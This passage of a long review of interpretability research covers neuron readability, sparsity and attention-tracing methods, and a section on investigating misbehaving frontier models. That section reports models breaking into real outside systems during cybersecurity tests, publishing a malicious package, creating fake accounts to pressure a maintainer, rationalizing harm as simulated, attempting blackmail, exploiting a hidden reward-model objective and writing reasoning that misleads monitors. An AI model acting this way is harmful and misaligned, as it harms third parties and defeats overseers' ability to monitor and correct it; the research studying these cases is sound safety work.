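Here g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. Multiplying that by u · x gives an activation of about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. A negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector, so it lowers the logits that a positive one raises.

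A neuron can therefore have one job at each pole and two jobs overall. Even if each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would do so in only 81% of neurons. The 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations an auditor considers and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and thinks the reason different things share a neuron matters more.

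This figure and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things, though many readers compared them. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. For 1.7% of the neurons, the correlation between predicted and real activations was above 0.7.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
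|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Pole |
| Standard | Explanation predicts activations | One main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 90% |

A neuron can have one obvious function even if nobody can predict its activation on each token, so the 2026 standard is easier to meet. The blog thezvi, which otherwise praises the essay, also says the comparison is not like for like.

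A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. Since the 2023 figure of 1.7% was for the same model, the increase must come from better tools and a different standard, not from newer models having neurons with clearer meanings. The sampling error is about four percentage points, but another auditor might define "one meaning" differently.

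### Removing the weak activations

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

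The researchers first tested whether the model needs all its neurons at once. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability of the correct token would fall by about 6% on average.

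This is good evidence that weak activations contribute little to ordinary predictions. If they mattered a lot, a description of a neuron's strong activations would leave out most of what it does. But the test does not show that the strong activations are readable. The researchers also kept a different set of neurons for each token, so a neuron they removed at one token may be essential at the next.

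A 2.9% rise in loss is also hard to judge. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, noted that the small effects SAEs have on loss can be equivalent to training with much less compute. If doubling the compute lowered a model's loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise would be like training it with about half as much. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Removing the J-space from Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly eliminated its two-step reasoning but left several other abilities intact.

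### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does in its circuits. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. This method is stricter than looking for a common theme in the texts that activate a neuron, because it groups two texts only if the model processes them similarly. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

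AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. To test the descriptions, researchers gave another model a description and a passage and asked it whether the neuron would be active. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this an easy test. A model told only that a neuron has something to do with American states could pick out a passage about Colorado from passages about cooking or football. Having it distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would test the description's limits much better. Even a judge with high accuracy could also be wrong in most of its positive answers in use, if active passages are rare. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and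 wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its positive answers would be right.

In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it was highly active. Removing the neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting in the simulated activations repairs some of the damage. The simulations recovered 73% of what could be restored:

recovery = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

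The score divides the damage repaired by the most that could be repaired, which can be less than the total damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be reversed, a score of 73% would mean reversing about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total.

This is the strongest of the results, since a vague description would not reveal how active a neuron is at each token. But it covers only high activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easiest to describe, and only one neuron at a time, while the rest of the model works normally. When researchers replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features, small errors built up from layer to layer, and simulating many neurons at once could have the same problem.

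The team also had a model write texts from the descriptions. Some of these texts activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that drives the neurons, but this test cannot reveal other causes that the descriptions miss.

### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needed per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss.

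| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number of neurons needed matters more to anyone who has to explain an output. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

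The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on whether it counts the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons if the shared expert is excluded from the count and about 18% if it is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same limit to 12%.

The group also raised the possibility that neurons in an MoE model's expert seem selective because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. In two other MoE models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also left testing whether 90% of poles have one main function to a later study.

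### From single neurons to a whole model

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning, IBTimes UK reports.

Tigges and colleagues' study partly answers this objection because it groups a neuron's activations by their role in the model rather than by how similar they seem to a person. Cammarata replies that a neuron with two or three meanings is no great obstacle, because researchers can list them. He also expects that the network treats those meanings as similar for a reason.

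Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. Even if researchers understand part of what each neuron does, they may not understand what several neurons do together. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real example, which researchers understood only when they studied many features together as one curve.

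Cammarata argues that a network gets easier to understand as researchers explain more of its neurons, because each explanation limits the possible explanations of neighbouring neurons, as in a crossword. He expects larger models to be easier to understand because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognize. On this view, researchers should map the whole network before they look for something like deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the further idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

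Other critics consider the essay's optimism premature. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and thinks the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field's progress.

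testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in exactly those situations, because the texts that would reveal a neuron's other role may be missing from the collection used to study it.

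### Circuits made of neurons

Whether neurons can be read is a separate question from whether a few of them are enough to explain a behaviour. Arora and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, in which a model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are", about 100 neurons were enough to control its behaviour. Earlier researchers found much larger circuits, partly because their units were the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside the MLP.

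A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues based their account of the Dallas question on fewer than a tenth of the influential neurons, choosing ones with meaningful descriptions. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a similar problem in Gemma 2 2B, where small sets of neurons had large causal effects but often played a general role, such as selecting an answer, rather than representing a clear concept.

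Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders in 2025. They kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold and treated the rest as error. A higher threshold leaves neurons that are easier to interpret but account for less of the computation. Transcoder features offered a better trade-off between interpretability and the share of the computation explained.

This does not contradict the later results, because transcoder features can be easier to read than neurons even if neurons are much more readable than researchers used to think. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the original model, so researchers don't need to train a replacement or check whether it computes its output in the same way. To choose between neurons and transcoder features for a particular purpose, researchers would need to use both to explain the same outputs of the same model and test the descriptions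 equally rigorously.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another option is to train models whose neurons are easier to trace from the start. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). Training forces most of these models' weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed the parts of the model that the task did not need, which left a small circuit.

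One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer do most of the early processing. One is active on both kinds of mark, while the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The second neuron's positive and negative values each have one clear meaning, and it has so few connections that researchers can trace how the model uses both.

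At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights had simpler circuits but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. These sparse models also need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Their small circuits do not show that ordinary models have such circuits, though OpenAI also reported early experiments that connect a sparse model to an existing model to explain the existing one.

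## Investigating misbehaviour in frontier models

When a model does something harmful, investigators can read a record of its actions and, if it reasons in writing, its stated reasons. Internal methods are worth the extra effort if they reveal something this text omits or gets wrong. Real incidents are a poor test of this because nobody knows the true explanation, so researchers have also practised on a model that other researchers had deliberately given a flaw.

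### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the secret aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained the model on documents about invented biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned more than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

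Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or its training. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim. Their methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, searching the training data and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the aim.

The game shows that an audit can find a hidden aim, but not how much studying the model's internals helped. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A team that found one of these documents would have had much of the answer without examining any activations. Giving one team only the weights and another only the data would be a better test. The J-lens later listed "reward" and "bias" in a model with this kind of aim, but the researchers who used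 it already knew what to expect.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

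In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first report in July, but now writes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

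The written reasoning itself gave grounds for doubt. The model noted that the protections on PyPI's registration page seemed like those of the real internet. In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was acting on real systems, the investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly identified only 1% as real in its reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to say whether each result was real and the original did not. But the original had left this unaddressed for only 27% of the results, and had described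 the other 72% as part of the simulation.

The investigators then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and let it continue from there many times. They did the same for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents:

| Model | Added to the transcript | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
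| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

With the signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but there was no clear change in how often it went ahead. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore does not explain its behaviour well. The plain statement stopped the upload, although in 22% of those reruns the model then looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

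Another experiment suggests that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

### What the activations added

None of this required access to the model's internals. The investigators also used two tools to look for signs in the activations that the model doubted its own account. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to rebuild the activation from its description, but the description is in words instead of feature strengths. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of texts. A high score for "perhaps" means that the model's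 state is similar to its usual state before that word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of sentences. The model had not written any such hedge. Similarly, of 234 actions for which the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, 44 (19%) had an NLA description in which the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

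Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. NLAs can invent details, and to interpret the 19% figure we would need to know how often they describe a simulated environment as real. Even an accurate description would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it. The Stripe page was real and looked real, so the activations might reflect that regardless of what the model had concluded.

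The investigators also paused the transcript at many points, asked the model whether it might be causing harm, and applied NLAs to its answers. For 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that denied any harm, the NLAs repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these may simply describe the text, because the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task.

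The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when told that no operator would read its answer, and in 13% otherwise. If it did and investigators asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. Anthropic puts more trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting, than in NLAs or the T-lens. In this investigation, the activations mostly added weak support for a conclusion the other evidence already suggested.

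### A replica of the internet and a company with the same name

The second incident involved an unnamed research model of roughly the same ability. Its target machine shut down partway through the test, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether this internet was real, concluded it was a sealed replica, and broke into the systems of unrelated organizations. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

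In this case, investigators used the NLAs to check whether the model had knowingly made excuses. The NLAs gave a consistent sign of this at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to continue. Otherwise, the analysis of the model's reasoning found no hidden belief that the environment was real.

The investigators also asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it then continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Using NLAs, the investigators found a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But a sign that appears in only about 5% of answers is easy to miss in a small sample. If the comparison consisted of the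 15 remaining answers, the chance of finding none would be nearly 50% if the sign were equally common there.

Questioning the model was again more informative. It at least partly conceded its bias every time the investigators pointed out that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one.

Internal methods had less to explain in the case of Opus 4.7, because the model wrote openly that its target was a real website. After failing to find the secret on the fictional company's system, it found a real company with almost the same name. It assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. As the table shows, its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence that the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible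 task, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so.

The investigation did not find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2–3% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, but these did not become more common during training.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into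 accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation for AISI. They studied what the model did, what it wrote and how it answered questions about what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

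The mismatch between answers and actions is strong evidence that the model could work out that the attack was harmful. It is weaker evidence that the model had the harm in mind while attacking, because the question may have prompted it to consider the harm for the first time. Researchers could investigate this by using an internal method to look for a representation of the harm in runs where nobody asks about it.

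Recreating an incident as a simulation also has a drawback, because a model that would behave well in reality might behave badly when it recognises that the situation is fake. Anthropic simulated its own incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model can conclude for invalid reasons that it is in a simulation and then act on that conclusion in the real world.

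### Suspicions that models do not write down

The opposite problem arises when a model behaves well because it suspects a test. If it doesn't write down that suspicion, only internal methods are likely to reveal it. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

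This is the clearest case of internal methods revealing something that the text does not contain. How much it matters depends on whether the suspicion affects behaviour, and researchers can test this by suppressing the suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the email-assistant scenario without intervention, but it did in a few runs when they removed words such as "fake" and "simulation" from its J-space.

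Internal evidence now also appears in system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to estimate which features most influenced an action. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

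In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. A "security bypass" feature that is active during a break-in is some evidence that the model noticed it was breaking a rule, but weaker evidence than the word "aware" suggests, because the feature might only represent the kind of action taking place. Researchers could test whether the feature influences the decision by suppressing it and checking whether the model becomes more or less willing to act.

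Researchers have done this kind of test with representations of emotions. Developments Today's *Anthropic links internal model states to dangerous behavior* describes a similar email-assistant scenario in which the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Anthropic tracked the rise of a "desperate" direction in the model's activations. According to Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated*, when the researchers strengthened this activity, the model became more likely to make threats and to take shortcuts on programming tasks it could not otherwise solve.

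The direction can therefore influence such behaviour, but this does not show how much it contributed to the original 22%. The researchers also wrote that their findings do not mean the model experiences emotions as people do.

### Why two teams changed course

In most of this work, researchers ask a narrow question about a particular model and use whatever method might answer it. Over about a year, two of the largest interpretability teams made such work their priority.

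In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work that directly addresses problems in making advanced AI go well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which stand in for the eventual goal. One such task is detecting harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after linear probes did better on this task.

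Proxy tasks can reveal that a method has little practical use even though it does well by its own measures. Today's models also show enough worrying behaviour to give researchers real problems to work on. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Nanda, presents the approach as a way to address safety problems in today's models. Nanda and colleagues give the example of steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognize tests. Steering requires a direction that changes the model's behaviour in the right way, but not a full account of how the model detects a test.

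Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research that describes how models think at other levels of abstraction.

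One reason is demand for investigations like those above, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

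This differs from the problem with Mythos 5, which wrote a great deal of misleading reasoning. Such reasoning can even fool an automated monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the PyPI incident because the model's text made the attack look like part of a permitted exercise. A monitor can ignore the text and look only at the model's actions, but this doesn't help if the sign of trouble is a thought that the model doesn't write down and acts on only later. Monitoring activations might catch such thoughts.

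In September, Anthropic trusted a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than its tools for examining the model's internals. If models come to write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to rely more on those tools. That possibility makes it more urgent to test the tools on models with known flaws, as in the auditing game.

### The case for continuing to reverse engineer whole models

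Supporters of full reverse engineering can argue that narrow investigations find mainly what someone thought to look for. With Mythos 5, the transcript showed investigators that the disagreement was about "real" and "simulated", so they knew what to look for in the activations. For other flaws, the transcript may not provide such a clue. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not covered a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and the company expects that other gaps remain.

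Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about jailbreaks. Developers can currently find them only by trial and error, and the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. If developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also argues that better understanding would let people use AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, such as in finance. A proxy task that measures how well a method detects known jailbreaks would not provide this kind of assurance.

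Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* compares neural networks with software, which engineers expect to be able to understand, edit and debug. Goodfire also expects research on models' internals to help with problems that are hard to monitor from outside, such as scheming and unfaithful reasoning. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the field's history gives it some support. The sparse autoencoders used on Mythos Preview came from the attempt to break whole models into understandable parts, and a team that judged every project by its results within 18 months might not have developed them.

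The main argument against seeking a complete account of a model is that no method has yet explained more than a small part of what a frontier model does. A complete account of Mythos 5 would also have helped little if it had arrived years after the incident. The disagreement is partly about how to divide researchers' time. Nanda and colleagues argue that more researchers who share their goals should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which leaves room for others to continue the older programme.

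## What the cases share and where the explanations fail

Across the main cases, researchers have used seven kinds of unit to explain outputs, from attention heads to written descriptions of activations.

| Case | Unit | Model | Intervention | Share accounted for | Repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Attention heads | GPT-2 small | Averaging out other heads | 87% of the logit difference | Partly; GPT-2 medium looks more complicated |
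| Golden Gate Bridge | SAE feature | Claude 3 Sonnet | Strengthening it | No figure | The method, on open models |
| "DAG" | CLT features | 18-layer research model | Reversing their sign | No figure | The method, on open models |
| 36 + 59 | CLT features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reversing their sign | No figure | Similar rules in Llama 3 8B |
| Line breaks | Curve in six dimensions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Removing or shifting the count | 95% of the variation between counts | Tests begun on open models |
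| Dallas | CLT features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swapping Texas for California | No figure | Yes, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Rhyme | CLT features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing or adding planned words | Planned words found in about half of poems | Partly; mostly weaker in open models |
| Unknown names | CLT features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Activating "known" features | No figure | Similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
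| Spider's legs | J-lens vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Swapping concepts | Swaps worked on 70% of 50 questions | Some findings, on one open model |
| Neuron descriptions | Neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Substituting simulated activations | 73% of what could be restored | Only the sparsity test |
| Malicious package | Descriptions of activations | Claude Mythos 5 | Editing the transcript only | No figure | Similar behaviour in a second incident |

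The percentages measure different things. The 87% is a share of one name's lead over another, the 70% is how often an intervention worked, and the 73% covers one neuron at a time while the rest of the model runs normally. For the cases without a percentage, a more complete explanation would also be harder to read. For an acronym prompt similar to the "DAG" one, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.58 for a graph of 27 nodes, 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.87 for 236.

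On almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran several paths in parallel. When it adds two numbers, for example, one path computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. Haiku also tends to store important information, such as planned rhymes, the width of a line and, often, features for harmful requests, at line breaks and punctuation. Its late layers contain features, such as one for "Austin" and one for "rabbit", that are active just before a likely word and lower that word's logit. These features resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and Lindsey and colleagues likewise suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

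### Attention without a reason

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph links "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the "Sally" logit. This shows that the model copied the name from there, but not how an induction head found it. Earlier methods had already explained that step in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backward.

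The same thing happens when a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B, and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. A head's query and key are both linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream is a sum of feature directions, the score that comes from multiplying them is a sum over pairs of features:

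score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 such terms, and the researchers look at the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of these heads alone made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts. On the question about 1945, the heads respond to "correct answer" features at the right option, and moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. How the model computes the "correct answer" features is still unclear, because error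 nodes hide the inputs these features receive from other tokens.

The method also revealed a mechanism that the team had not expected. When a user asks whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so Haiku may be able to check a sum without first calculating it.

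A head's score for one position still does not explain its attention pattern, because the position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. With two positions, a score of 3 gives a weight of 88% if the other score is 1, but only 50% if the other score is also 3. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs behind every score, but have no automatic way of finding which competing positions matter. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they used sparse autoencoders at every layer to keep each edge one layer long. This made edges that pass through an MLP nonlinear, a problem that transcoders had solved.

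Knowing what a head does on one prompt can also mislead. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for examining a head's behaviour on many kinds of text, to re-examine a head that helps Haiku measure line widths. They found that it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. When they varied the year in one prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that the feature pairs had not revealed. The head that selects multiple-choice answers seems to find whatever the text has marked as relevant, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions.

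Other researchers have tried to replace attention layers with simpler parts, as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses thousands of small heads, few of them active at once, each writing in a single direction. It reports that these heads are about as interpretable as SAE features. Luger and colleagues object that such methods break up behaviours that need many output directions, such as copying any token, and leave the matching of queries with keys as complicated as before. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides this matching into a few interpretable parts and measures how much of the attention score they leave unexplained. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP.

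### Paths that end in an error

An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be followed any further back. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

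This is probably because the transcoder learned from ordinary text and reconstructs such a strange prompt badly. The gap is unfortunate because many jailbreaks rely on strange text. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns, and switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more than adding size. Neither ensures good results on text unlike the training data. Readers can at least check a graph's replacement score, which was only 0.61 in the better of the two graphs for the patent prompt.

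Wrong labels can hide just as much, and no score measures them. The researchers first looked only at example texts and thought the "6 + 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 addition problems. Refusals have no such complete list of test cases, and a model may have dozens of refusal features that differ only slightly.

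### Features that are switched off

An inactive feature adds nothing to any edge in an attribution graph, so the software leaves it out, even when its inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because "known" features have switched off the "can't answer" group. A standard graph shows what promoted "Basketball" but omits the "can't answer" features, which would otherwise have caused a refusal.

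Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit by comparing the question about Jordan with the one about the invented Michael Batkin, and studying features that were active in either. This works if researchers can think of a suitable second prompt, which requires some idea of the mechanism. But attribution graphs are appealing largely because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed. Including every inactive feature is also impractical because there are tens of millions.

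Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the invented numbers for the Jordan question, the "can't answer" group had a total input of −6, including −10 from the "known" features. Removing that −10 would raise the total to 4 and activate the group, so the search would find it. But models often have redundant features. If two separate features each contributed −5, removing either one would leave the total at −1, and the search would miss the group.

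### How far to trust an arrow

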